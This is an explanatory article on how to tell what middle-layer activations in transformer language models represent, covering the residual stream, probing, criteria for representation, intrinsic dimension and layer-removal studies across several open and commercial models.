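# Middle-layer activations in language models: how to tell what they represent

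## What happens between a language model's input and its output

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes, for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Almost all current models are transformers, which process the text through a stack of layers. Each layer computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. The first activations encode little more than which words are in the input, and the last ones encode the prediction. The middle ones are harder to describe. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such models, have found patterns there that vary with a city's location, the state of a game board, or the task, such as translating a word or finding its opposite. These patterns don't necessarily represent the things they vary with, and determining whether they do requires some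 knowledge of how the model works.

### From text to vectors

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common name like "Jordan" is usually a single token, but rarer names are split into several. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the name "Pietro Mennea", which becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

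For each token, the model looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) in a table it learned during training. This vector is called the token's embedding, and in gpt-oss-120b it has 2,880 entries. The embedding doesn't depend on the surrounding text, so "Jordan" starts with the same vector in a sentence about the basketball player as in one about the country.

The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer contains two kinds of component, attention heads and an MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron"). If h(ℓ) is the residual stream at one position after layer ℓ, and a(ℓ) and m(ℓ) are the outputs of that layer's attention heads and MLP, then

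h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

In this formula, each component adds to the old vector rather than overwriting it, so the stream at layer ℓ is the embedding plus everything the components so far have added. This lets us ask which component contributed what. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, credits this view of the transformer to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

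An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. If each word of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" is one token, the 36 layers of gpt-oss-120b produce 6 × 36 = 216 activations for this prompt. Each contains 2,880 numbers, for a total of 622,080, counting only the residual stream after each layer. Larger models produce more. Kimi K3, for example, has 93 layers and vectors of 7,168 numbers, according to Moonshot's model card.

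DeepSeek (2026) widened the residual stream of its V4 models into several parallel vectors, which the model mixes into one vector of ordinary size before each layer. Kimi K3 instead adds connections across layers and weights them with attention scores (Raschka, *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*). *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 groups its layers into eight blocks, and that a component can draw on the embedding, the summaries of finished blocks and the running total of the current one. "The activation at layer 40" is therefore less definite for these models than for older ones, and a study of them has to specify which vector it means. Most experiments on what activations represent used models with the plain design.

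### Directions, subspaces and the dot product

A single entry of such a vector may not mean anything on its own. Researchers more often look for a direction, which is a fixed vector in the same space. They measure how far an activation extends along it by taking the dot product, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results.

A two-dimensional example shows how this works. Suppose the direction u = (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1, corresponds to basketball. The activation (5, 1) has a dot product with u of 5 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 4.6. The activation (2, 5) also gives 2 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.6 = 4.6, so both contain the same amount of "basketball" and differ in something else. For (−1, 3), the dot product is only 1.0. The same direction can also be used to change this value. Adding 2u to the activation gives (0.6, 4.2) and raises its dot product with u by exactly 2, to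 3.0.

A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few directions. For example, the multiples of u form a line, which is a one-dimensional subspace of the plane. In a space of thousands of dimensions, layers can reserve a subspace of only a few dimensions for passing information to each other. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that earlier layers write features into small subspaces from which later layers read them. One such subspace it found in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has three dimensions.

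The idea that concepts lie along directions is a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues call it a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and researchers still disagree about when single neurons or curved surfaces give a better description.

### Attention heads, MLP blocks and the unembedding

Attention heads are the only components that move information between token positions. At every position, a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to produce three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. To compute how much the position "of" receives from the position "Jordan", the head takes the dot product of the query at "of" with the key at "Jordan" and divides by a constant. It does the same for every other position it can draw on, and the softmax function then converts these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. With only two positions and scores of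 2 and 0, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. The head multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results, and uses a fourth matrix to turn the sum into a full-width vector, which it adds to the residual stream at "of". Each layer of gpt-oss-120b has 64 heads.

A position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so nothing computed at "Jordan" depends on the words after it. A head can also draw on earlier positions only at its own layer (*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025). If a fact first appears at "Jordan" after layer 6, no head in layer 3 can copy it to later positions.

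An MLP block processes each position separately. In the standard form, it multiplies the stream by a matrix, adds a constant to each result, applies a simple nonlinear function (setting negative numbers to zero, in the original transformer), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's width. The nonlinear step lets the block respond to combinations. Suppose a hidden unit adds the strength of "first name Michael" to the strength of "surname Jordan" and subtracts 1. If each strength is either 0 or 1, the unit outputs 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise, which is a logical AND. The second matrix can then write something about this particular man into the stream. A purely linear step would also write some of it for people who share only one of his names. Real models seem to spread this work over many units and several layers.

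After the last layer comes the unembedding, a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a row with the final vector is that token's score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each word in the vocabulary therefore has its own direction in the final layer's space, and the prediction depends on how far the last vector extends along each of them. (The model also rescales vectors before they enter a block. Most analyses leave this out of the formulas, since it changes little in the argument.)

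### One prompt, layer by layer

A competent model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". The interpretability team at Google DeepMind worked out in some detail how Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, does this. The team took 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football, kept those for whom the model gave the correct sport more than 50% probability, and placed one completed example about golf before each prompt.

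The model first combines the two names, because neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone determines a sport. In the first two layers (numbered 0 and 1), attention heads copy information about "Michael" into the stream at "Jordan". They write it to a different part of the space from the surname, so "Duncan" as a first name stays distinct from "Duncan" as a surname. The stream at "Jordan" then contains both names, but the sport is still hard to read off with a dot product.

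The MLP blocks in layers 2 to 6 add the sport step by step at the "Jordan" position. By layer 6, a linear readout identifies the sport for about 90% of the athletes, and accuracy improves little after layer 8. The attention heads contribute little to this stage, since replacing their outputs with averages from layer 2 onwards lowered accuracy only slightly. The rest of the prompt also matters little, since the sport was still fairly easy to read at the last name token when the input was only a start marker and the athlete's name.

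The model therefore represents the sport before it processes the word "sport". *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which uses the same example, compares the process to a database lookup with the full name as the key. The lookup returns "Chicago" along with "basketball", because at the "Jordan" position the model has no information yet about which fact will be needed. The review also gives a reason to expect a consistent direction for "basketball": many later computations could use the fact, for many different players, and with a shared format they don't each need their own. This is an argument from efficiency, and the review expects exceptions where only one later component uses a concept.

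The model then has to move the fact from "Jordan" to "of", where it makes its prediction. In Pythia 2.8B, a few attention heads do most of this, especially head 20 of layer 16. That head attends from the final position to the last token of the name, and its output directly raises the correct sport's score. When researchers replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a fixed linear readout, built from that head's weights and the unembedding rows for the three sports, accuracy fell from 100% to 98%.

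The test covered only three sports, but the outline agrees with what Geva and colleagues had found for many kinds of facts in GPT-2 and GPT-J. They blocked attention from the final position to the name, a few layers at a time, and in the middle-to-upper layers this reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words ("plays the sport of", in the Jordan case) reduced it by 35 to 45%, and did so at earlier layers. So the final position first receives the relation that the sentence asks about and then the information about the person. They also used the unembedding to convert the activation at the last name token into words. For the quarterback Joe Montana, the words at layer 22 of GPT-J included "football", "NFL", "retired" and "quarterback". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject.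 The last step, in which attention heads extract the right attribute, occurred in about 70% of predictions, and the rest worked in some other way. All of these figures come from prompts that the models answered correctly.

Which component does the lookup may depend on the model family. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the analysis on newer models and found that early MLP blocks played their familiar role in GPT and LLaMA models, while early attention contributed more in small models built on Alibaba's Qwen. Their evidence is somewhat mixed, since corrupting the attention outputs had hardly any effect in the Qwen models, and they rely on a blunter test that deletes the outputs of five layers at a time. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) reports that in the larger Qwen2.5-7B, as in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the MLP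 outputs at the last token of a name favour that subject's attributes over those of other subjects. It seems safe to conclude that facts about a person collect at the end of the name, but how much each kind of component contributes is less settled.

### What it would mean for a pattern to stand for something

In the strict sense, a representation is an activation pattern that carries information about something and that the model uses as information about that thing. A world representation is about a property of the situation that a text describes or that produced the text. The basketball pattern at "Jordan" is a candidate, since it correlates with a fact about a man. A task representation is about what the model should do with its input, regardless of the specific input.

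A candidate of the second kind appears in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), in which Anthropic's researchers gave the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "Count to five and introspect deeply." They examined its activations with the Jacobian lens, which lists the words an activation would, on average over contexts, make the model more likely to produce. While the model wrote out the numbers, the lens listed counting words in the middle layers, along with "halfway" and "done". In the last few layers, it listed the next word of the output instead. The counting words could come from "Count" in the prompt. "Halfway" is harder to explain that way because it occurs in neither the prompt nor the answer, and it fits a pattern that tracks the model's progress through the task.

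Both halves of the definition can fail. Some information about a subject is already present in the embeddings of the name's tokens, before any layer has run. Geva and colleagues found that for the best single token of a name, 19% of the top 50 words in GPT-2 were related to the subject, and 29% in GPT-J. A readout at "Jordan" could therefore succeed partly because of the word itself. A pattern could also vary faithfully with the sport without any later layer using it. In the Jordan case, there is evidence that later layers do use the pattern, since the model's answer changed when the Google DeepMind team swapped the part of the activation that their readout relied on. Until someone does comparable work on a pattern that tracks a city's location, a game board or a task, it remains an open question whether the pattern stands for the thing or only varies with it.

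## Stating what would make an activation pattern a representation

The claim that the activation at "Jordan" represents basketball can be tested only if we know what would count against it. Machine-learning researchers often call any activation between input and output a representation, and in that sense the claim can't be false. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, quotes the philosopher Ramsey's complaint that such usage leaves an "utterly vacuous" theory.

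A stricter sense of "representation" needs conditions that some patterns don't meet. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three from the philosophy of cognitive science: the activations carry information about a property, the model uses that information to perform its task, and the activations could misrepresent the property. Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory, not as a finished definition. Yetman drops the third condition and instead requires behaviour that holds up when circumstances change. Together the two proposals give four conditions, here called information, use, error and range.

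### Information

If a pattern stands in for an athlete's sport, it has to differ, at least on average, between athletes of different sports. The usual measure is mutual information,

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where Z is the property, h is the activation, H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activation. With three equally common sports, H(Z) is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. An activation that settles the sport leaves no uncertainty, so it carries all 1.58 bits. If it only ever rules out one sport and leaves the other two equally likely, 1 bit of uncertainty remains and it carries 0.58. In practice, Harding tests for information by training a probe, a small predictor that reads the property from activations. A probe with a low enough error guarantees a minimum of mutual information. The measure applies to activations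 from many inputs, since a single vector has nothing to vary with.

A pattern can lack this information and still control the model's answers. Suppose a model answers "basketball" when the activation at an athlete's name extends far along some direction and "baseball" otherwise, but how far it extends depends only on the length of the name. The direction determines every answer, including the wrong ones, but it carries no information about sport if name length is unrelated to sport.

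Real cases are less extreme. Usually the pattern carries information about something slightly different from what it is thought to represent. Beckmann and Queloz, in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a direction that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024. It was active for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and for pictures of it. A direction for bridges, or for famous landmarks, would also be active for all of these. The researchers therefore also checked which inputs activated the direction, and found that only inputs about this particular bridge produced the strongest activations.

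### Use

Almost everything correlates with something. In Yetman's example, a printed map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory, but a driver navigating with the map doesn't use that information. Language models are especially likely to contain information they don't use. Beckmann and Queloz note that any model that compresses text efficiently will contain quantities that correlate with whatever produced the text.

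Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, describe a simple way for an activation pattern to fail the use condition. Suppose an activation has two parts. The first contains a model of the world, but the later layers read only the second, which contains a copy of the same information. The first part is then informative in every context, and whenever it is wrong, the copy and the answer are wrong too. An observer who only watched the language model run would find that the first part met the other three conditions. But changing it would have no effect, because no later layer reads it.

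Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, found a milder version of this in real models. They placed fruit names on a hidden grid and gave the model a random walk over it, written as a list of fruits, each a neighbour of the last. After a few example pairs, the model had to name the fruit two steps to the right of a new one. Some prompts began with demonstrations, which were complete examples of the task on other grids with the fruits in different places. The demonstrations improved accuracy in all three Qwen3 models the team examined most closely. A probe could decode which fruits were neighbours about equally well with and without them. But removing the part of the activations that the probe relied on harmed predictions more with demonstrations than without, relative to removing a random part of the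 same size. So the grid was present in the activations in both cases, but the models used it more when given demonstrations.

Any damage to an activation can make the output worse, so Harding requires the output to change in a way that matches the property the pattern is supposed to represent. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. If a pattern represents whether the subject is singular or plural, removing it should bring the two closer to 50% each. A shift to "was" at 99% and "were" at 1% would also count as worse performance if the right answer is "is", but it would not be evidence that the pattern represents grammatical number, because the model would still be choosing the singular. Harding also requires the intervention to leave information about other properties more or less intact, which is difficult when the same activation values encode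 several properties.

### Error

An explanation in terms of representations should cover a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model from Google, judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb. On this explanation, BERT has a pattern for parts of speech, but the pattern has the wrong value here. The researcher can test this by moving the activation towards the value for nouns and leaving everything else unchanged. If the probability of "grammatical" doesn't rise, the explanation fails for that activation.

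As a representation of which token is in the input, the embedding of "Jordan" meets every condition except this one. It carries complete information about the token, later layers use it, and it works in every context. But it can't be wrong, because the model looks it up in a table, so all we learn from it is that the token is there.

Correlation doesn't explain what makes an activation value wrong. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses the philosopher Fred Dretske's notion of information. In his sense, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so, which means the information can't be false. Mutual information allows exceptions, but its formula doesn't classify any of them as mistakes. One common answer is that a state is wrong when it fails to perform its function. Beckmann and Queloz report an argument that training gives internal states functions by selecting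 them for their effects, much as evolution does for organs. On this view, a state whose function is to register the Golden Gate Bridge is in error when it responds to something else.

Not everyone accepts the condition. Yetman notes that a map with correct highways and wrong side streets still works for a driver who stays on the highways. Conversely, someone who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, consider the condition redundant for beliefs, since a pattern that marks sentences as true or false can always mark one wrongly. These seem to be good reasons not to include error in the definition of "representation", but weaker reasons to leave it out of an experiment. The highway map is still wrong about the side streets, and a driver who turns off the highway will notice. Anyone making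 a claim about a model therefore has to name the inputs on which an error would matter.

### Range

A representation should do more than supply stored answers, just as a map of Toronto helps with any route in the city. Yetman illustrates the rival explanation, that language models retrieve stored answers, with a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so gives no answer for 13 × 12. Harding defines representation relative to a single task. This suits an experiment on that task, but Yetman thinks it gives up too much of what makes explanations based on representations useful.

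Attempts to find a pattern for truth show how easily a narrow set of inputs misleads. Herrmann and Levinstein ask four things of a belief-like pattern:

- accuracy on questions where the model should know the answer
- coherence, so that logically related sentences get compatible values
- uniformity, so that the same way of reading it works across subjects
- use by the model in producing its output

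Earlier researchers had trained probes on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", and on one set of common facts the probes were right more than 80% of the time. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even for probes trained on some other negated sentences. The probes had evidently detected something that accompanies truth in affirmative sentences, which could be many things, such as whether a statement is common online.

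Nobody showed that the models used what those probes found, so the truth case may also fail the requirement that the model use the pattern. The fruit grids are a cleaner example because, with demonstrations, the pattern carries information about the grid and removing the pattern harms predictions. But the same probe can't read the grid when the prompt has no demonstrations, while a probe trained separately on such prompts can. Without demonstrations, the information is in other directions, so a claim about one fixed set of directions fails even though the model encodes the grid in both cases.

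Herrmann and Levinstein would allow for this if someone had a rule for where to look in each context. Without such a rule, it is better to make a narrower claim. Li and colleagues call a world model "local" when it works only for some inputs, and they suspect that general-purpose systems contain only local ones. Friedman and Duede (2026) are more pessimistic, arguing in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that attempts to match internal patterns with beliefs are too fragile and that interpretability should start from behaviour. But behaviour is also limited as evidence. As Li and colleagues observe, a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, and few people would say that it has a model of the game.

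### The deflationary reply

If a pattern meets all four conditions, we know what it correlates with, what happens when we change it, and for which inputs this holds. Does calling it a representation add anything?

The philosopher Frances Egan, writing about brains and not language models, argues that a theory can explain why an organism succeeds without saying what its internal states represent. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, she says that a theory of a cognitive capacity consists of the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, the algorithm and structures that compute it, and the facts about which internal states go with which things in the environment. She calls statements about what a state represents a "gloss", an informal description that researchers choose for their purposes. When a frog sees prey, for example, an internal state correlates with flies,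 with food, and with small dark moving things. A biologist interested in survival may say that the state represents food, while one interested in the prey-catching mechanism may say that it represents a small dark moving thing. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, quote a passage from Egan's 2025 book in which she calls a computational theory's commitment to meaning "merely apparent".

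A commenter on Egan's summary objected that "prey-catching mechanism" is already an interpretation, so the theory can't be free of gloss. Egan replied that researchers do describe what they want to explain in terms of meaning, but their explanation need not refer to meaning. In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, Heemskerk (2025) accepts Egan's standards for what belongs in a theory but argues that representational content can meet them. What a state represents must help to determine which state it is, so that changing what it represents would change what the system does or how it does it. What it represents must also depend on some natural relation and not on the researcher's convenience. Heemskerk argues that a study of face recognition by Chang and Tsao meets both standards, because what the system can distinguish and decode limits what its states could represent. *How Causal Abstraction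 Underpins* (2025) similarly ties content to the algorithm the system implements, and warns that loose rules for matching algorithms to networks would admit too many representations.

The dispute has little effect on which experiments to run, since a deflationist can accept every measurement. But the choice of description isn't always a matter of convenience, because different descriptions can lead to different predictions. "Fly" and "small dark moving thing" lead to different predictions about the response to a moving pellet. "Golden Gate Bridge" and "famous landmark" lead to different predictions about the response to the Eiffel Tower. Egan's view is most convincing where two descriptions lead to the same predictions for every input that anyone could try.

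### The working definition in experiments

Experimenters commonly use fewer conditions. Matsutani and colleagues, following Li and colleagues, say that a language model contains a world model if a relevant property of the world behind the data can be recovered from the model's activations and those activations causally contribute to its predictions. They call such activations world representations. This definition covers information and use but leaves out error and range. Its condition on use is also weak, because an activation can contribute causally without contributing as information about the property, as in the "was" and "were" example.

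The longer version in Li and colleagues is stricter. Let w be the state of the world, x the text that comes from it, and z the activation that the model computes from x. The activation contains a world model if there is a simple function g such that

g(z) = φ(w)

where φ(w) is some simple description of the world. Reading the activation then gives the same result as looking at the world, at least approximately. Their example is a network trained on Amazon reviews. Here φ(w) is the reviewer's sentiment as a human would label it, and g reads the value of a single neuron. Both functions have to be simple because a complicated g could work out the answer by itself.

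Li and colleagues then exclude trivial cases. They call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function could read the property from the input, and "emergent" only if none could read it from the output. They call it "causal" only if some aspect of the output depends on g(z). The network wrote negative text when researchers fixed the sentiment neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. This comes close to the error condition, since a wrong value should then lead to a correspondingly wrong output. Experiments that only remove a pattern can show that the output gets worse, but not that it follows a wrong value.

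### A claim sheet

It helps to write the claim down before running the experiment, in enough detail that a particular result would refute it. The sheet below does this for the fruit grids, where the claim is that a two-dimensional subspace represents each fruit's position on the hidden grid. Matsutani and colleagues ran the removal test in the sheet, applying it after every layer. Li and colleagues give a reason to act on several layers, since a transformer may read and write the same pattern at many of them. The sheet adds a swap to test the error condition.

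| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Variable | The position of each fruit on the hidden grid |
| Values | The 16 positions of a 4 × 4 grid, as two coordinates; rotated and mirrored grids count as the same |
| Layer | Layer 20 of Qwen3-4B-Base for reading the pattern; every layer for changing it |
| Token position | All tokens of each fruit's name in the last random walk, averaged over its occurrences |
| Range of inputs | New random walks of length 48 to 80, after eight demonstrations with the fruits in other places |
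| Predicted effect of an intervention | Removing the subspace lowers accuracy on "two steps to the right" more than removing a random two-dimensional subspace. Swapping two fruits' values in the subspace makes the model answer as if they had traded places on the grid. |
| Result that would refute the claim | Removal does no more harm than removing the random subspace, or the answers after a swap don't fit the new positions |

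## How patterns form across the layers, and which layers to examine

The claim sheet for the fruit grids specifies layer 20 of Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 36 layers. A similar claim about another pattern also requires choosing a layer, and a poor choice can produce a false negative. The model may not have computed the information by layer 2, and the components that use it may already have run by layer 30. There are general reasons to start in the middle, and measurements on many models mostly support them, although "the middle" is a wide range that varies between models.

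### Why a model has to store intermediate results

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A model that answers in steps has to find France first and then look up its capital. Layers run in a fixed order, so a layer that looks up capitals can use "France" only if an earlier layer has already written it. In between, the residual stream has to hold it, which is why *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the stream as a shared memory. (A model may also have memorised the answer to the whole question, in which case it needs no intermediate result.)

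A shared format can greatly reduce how much a model has to learn. Suppose 10 components can each identify a country from a landmark, a dish or a language, and 20 later components each use the country to find its capital, currency or neighbours. If every pair had its own format, the model would have to learn 200 formats, but with one shared format it has to learn only 10 ways of writing it and 20 ways of reading it.

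A pattern can't appear before the layers that compute it, and it is useless after the last component that could read it. Towards the end, the residual stream also has to hold the prediction in the form that the unembedding reads, so the layers to examine are roughly those in between. How early a pattern appears should depend on how much computation it takes. In Pythia 2.8B, for example, an athlete's sport was readable within the first quarter of the layers. A result that depends on several earlier results should appear later.

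### The peak in intrinsic dimension

One way to find where the processing changes is to measure the intrinsic dimension of the activations. The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of independent quantities needed to locate a point within the set, at least locally. Points along a curled wire have three coordinates each, but their intrinsic dimension is 1, because the distance along the wire is enough to locate any of them.

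The estimate comes from distances between neighbours. If points spread evenly over d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows as r to the power d. Let r(k) be the distance from a point to its k-th nearest neighbour. To take in twice as many neighbours, the distance then has to grow by a factor of

r(2k) / r(k) ≈ 2^(1/d)

This factor is 2 on a wire, about 1.41 on a flat sheet, and only about 1.07 in ten dimensions. An estimator finds the value of d that best fits the measured ratios.

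Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, measured intrinsic dimension across the layers of five models, each with 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. They gave the models sets of 10,000 text snippets, each 20 tokens long, and recorded the activation at the last token. The intrinsic dimension was far below 4,096 at every layer, on the order of ten, but it rose to a peak partway through. In four of the models, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, an older model from Meta, it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23.

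Two checks suggest that the peak reflects something the models learned to do with ordered text. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens, the dimension stayed low in every layer. In Pythia, the untrained model had no peak, and the peak became clearer in copies saved later in training.

They also trained probes to test what information could be read at each depth. Sentence length became harder to read from about the start of the peak. Probes for detecting two swapped words, a word that didn't belong, or two events in an implausible order reached their best accuracy, or close to it, within the peak and stayed near that level afterwards. So the model seems to first represent the sentence as a whole at the peak. Models with an earlier peak also predicted text better (a rank correlation of 0.65 between the start of the peak and the average prediction error), but the 15 data points come from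 only five models.

The same team measured how similar two layers were by taking each snippet's nearest neighbour at one layer and checking how near it ranked at the other. If it still ranks among the nearest, the two layers group the texts similarly. A snippet's neighbours at the peak bore little relation to its neighbours in the first layer, but they tended to match its neighbours at the peak of a different model. This suggests that separately developed models arrive at similar groupings.

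Another common way to compare layers is centered kernel alignment (CKA). It measures how similar each pair of inputs is at one layer, does the same at another layer, and compares the two sets of similarities. *an exploration of the j lens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applied CKA to the Jacobian lens and found an early block of layers, a middle block and a very short final block, similar to the pattern in Anthropic's models.

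However, the peak isn't a reliable landmark. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* that the intrinsic dimension falls in the middle layers instead of rising. They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B, recorded activations while the model wrote out solutions to school mathematics problems, and used a different estimator. Any of these differences could explain the opposite result. The sampling is a likely cause, because successive steps of one solution resemble each other far more than unrelated snippets do, but neither study tests this.

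### What happens without a layer

Removing a layer is a more direct way to find out what it contributes. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. When they deleted a layer, the residual stream skipped it. The models still kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. Swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one, so some of what these layers do doesn't depend on their exact order. Deleting or moving the first layer, however, ruined the output.

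This tolerance makes sense if each layer only adds to the stream, because the other layers' additions are still there. Lad and colleagues combined this result with several other measurements and proposed that models process text in four stages.

| Stage | What the layers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens, and the model fails without its first layer |
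| Feature engineering | Work out properties of the text from its context | Probes improve quickly, while the unembedding shows little progress towards a prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn these properties into candidates for the next token | From about halfway, MLP blocks contribute more, and neurons appear that raise the probability of particular tokens |
| Residual sharpening | Remove leftovers and narrow down the prediction | Neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens outnumber those that raise it |

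The Jordan example fits the first half of this scheme because the model combines the names before it adds the sport. Lad and colleagues warn that the stages have fuzzy boundaries and can overlap, and that the scheme describes an average over many tokens.

The line between working out properties and predicting is especially doubtful. The evidence for it comes from applying the unembedding to earlier layers, but the unembedding can only decode the last layer's format. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained a linear correction for each layer to translate its activations into that format. With this correction, the token that the model would eventually predict ranked first about 20% of the time after the first layer in two models with 32 billion parameters. The plain unembedding showed almost nothing at that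 layer. Prediction could plausibly start this early, since some next tokens are easy to guess from the current word alone, such as "States" after "United".

Lombardo and colleagues divided each of eight models into three phases, based on how much the directions these corrections rely on shift from layer to layer. On average, the phases took up 20%, 59% and 21% of the depth. In larger models of the same family, most of the extra layers were in the middle phase. Each additional layer lengthened that phase by about 0.9 layers in Qwen2.5 and 0.6 in OLMo 2, while the last phase hardly grew. A layer at the same percentage of depth can therefore be in different phases in a small and a large model.

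Averages over many texts also hide layers that matter a lot for one task. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) removed layers of OLMo one at a time and measured accuracy on ten datasets. Removing layer 16 reduced accuracy by 66% on average, while removing layer 14 reduced it by about 41% on a set of mathematics problems and about 1% on a set of programming tasks.

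Many researchers use a test of a layer's importance that takes less compute. They measure the angle between the vector that enters the layer and the vector that leaves it, and if the two point in nearly the same direction, they assume the layer does little. Layer 16 of OLMo looks unimportant by this test. But Hinostroza and colleagues explain that later layers can amplify a small change, and they prove that in the extreme case, removing the layer that makes the smallest change can take a transformer from perfect accuracy to zero. The size of a layer's change is therefore a poor guide to which layers to examine.

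### Which layers give the most readable information

For a long time, people who used a language model's activations for other tasks, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative, took them from the last layer. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) compared layers on 32 such tasks and found that intermediate layers consistently gave better results. We would expect this if the last layers discard information that isn't needed to predict the next token.

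Each layer also contains several vectors, and choosing among them matters about as much as choosing the layer. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained over 144,000 linear probes at eight points within each layer, including the attention output, the inside of the MLP block and the residual stream at the end of the layer. About 54,000 of the probes were for nine language models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on 24 text classification tasks. The rest were for vision models, where the best points differed from those in language models.

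In the language models, the best combination of layer and point improved on the last layer's residual stream by 2 to 4 percentage points. Choosing the best layer but still using the residual stream gave only 39% of that gain on average. In eight of the nine models, the best point was the rescaled copy of the stream that enters the MLP block. At 60% of the depth, this copy beat the last layer by 2.4 percentage points on average, while the ordinary stream at the same depth ranged from 1.1 percentage points worse than the last layer to 1.3 better. The rescaled copy can't contain information that was missing from the stream when it was copied, so the information is probably just easier to read with a probe in that form. If a probe finds nothing in the residual stream, it is therefore worth trying the other vectors before concluding that the information is missing.

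Features that work well for classification could still be tied to particular words. Zhang and colleagues tested this with sequences that follow a simple rule, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which both have the form ABBA. They trained a probe to identify the rule from what each layer added to the stream, using sequences built from one list of words, and tested it on a second list that shared no words with the first. The probe transferred best in the middle layers. A probe for the word itself did worse at about the same depth. Transfer to new words is stronger evidence for an abstract pattern than accuracy on a single dataset, because the probe can't succeed by recognising words.

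This evidence shows only that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, Zhang and colleagues scored attention heads by how much they combine information from other heads, and the high-scoring heads were mostly in the middle layers. In Gemma 3 12B, removing the highest-scoring heads first lowered accuracy more than removing heads at random, and removing the lowest-scoring heads first lowered it least. Middle layers therefore matter for the task. But the score measures only how strong each head's output is over time, and nobody checked whether the removed heads carried the ABBA rule.

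### How a pattern settles on one value

If a mid-layer pattern represents something like a country, in-between values often make no sense, because a city is in either France or Spain. We might therefore expect the model to push an ambiguous activation towards one value or the other.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for this by mixing activations. They took two prompts, recorded the activations A and B at the last token after the first layer, and replaced A with

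A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α between 0 and 1. At α = 0.1, for example, the activation is 90% A and 10% B. The rest of the model then ran as usual, and they measured how far its final activation had moved.

For the prompts "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" as the last word, the output hardly changed as α increased, then jumped, then hardly changed again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions, which are sets of activations within which a small change makes almost no difference to the output. For "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a steady rate, which they take to mean that both activations lie in the same region. That interpretation is less certain because they scaled each curve to its own total change, so a steady line doesn't show that the total change was small.

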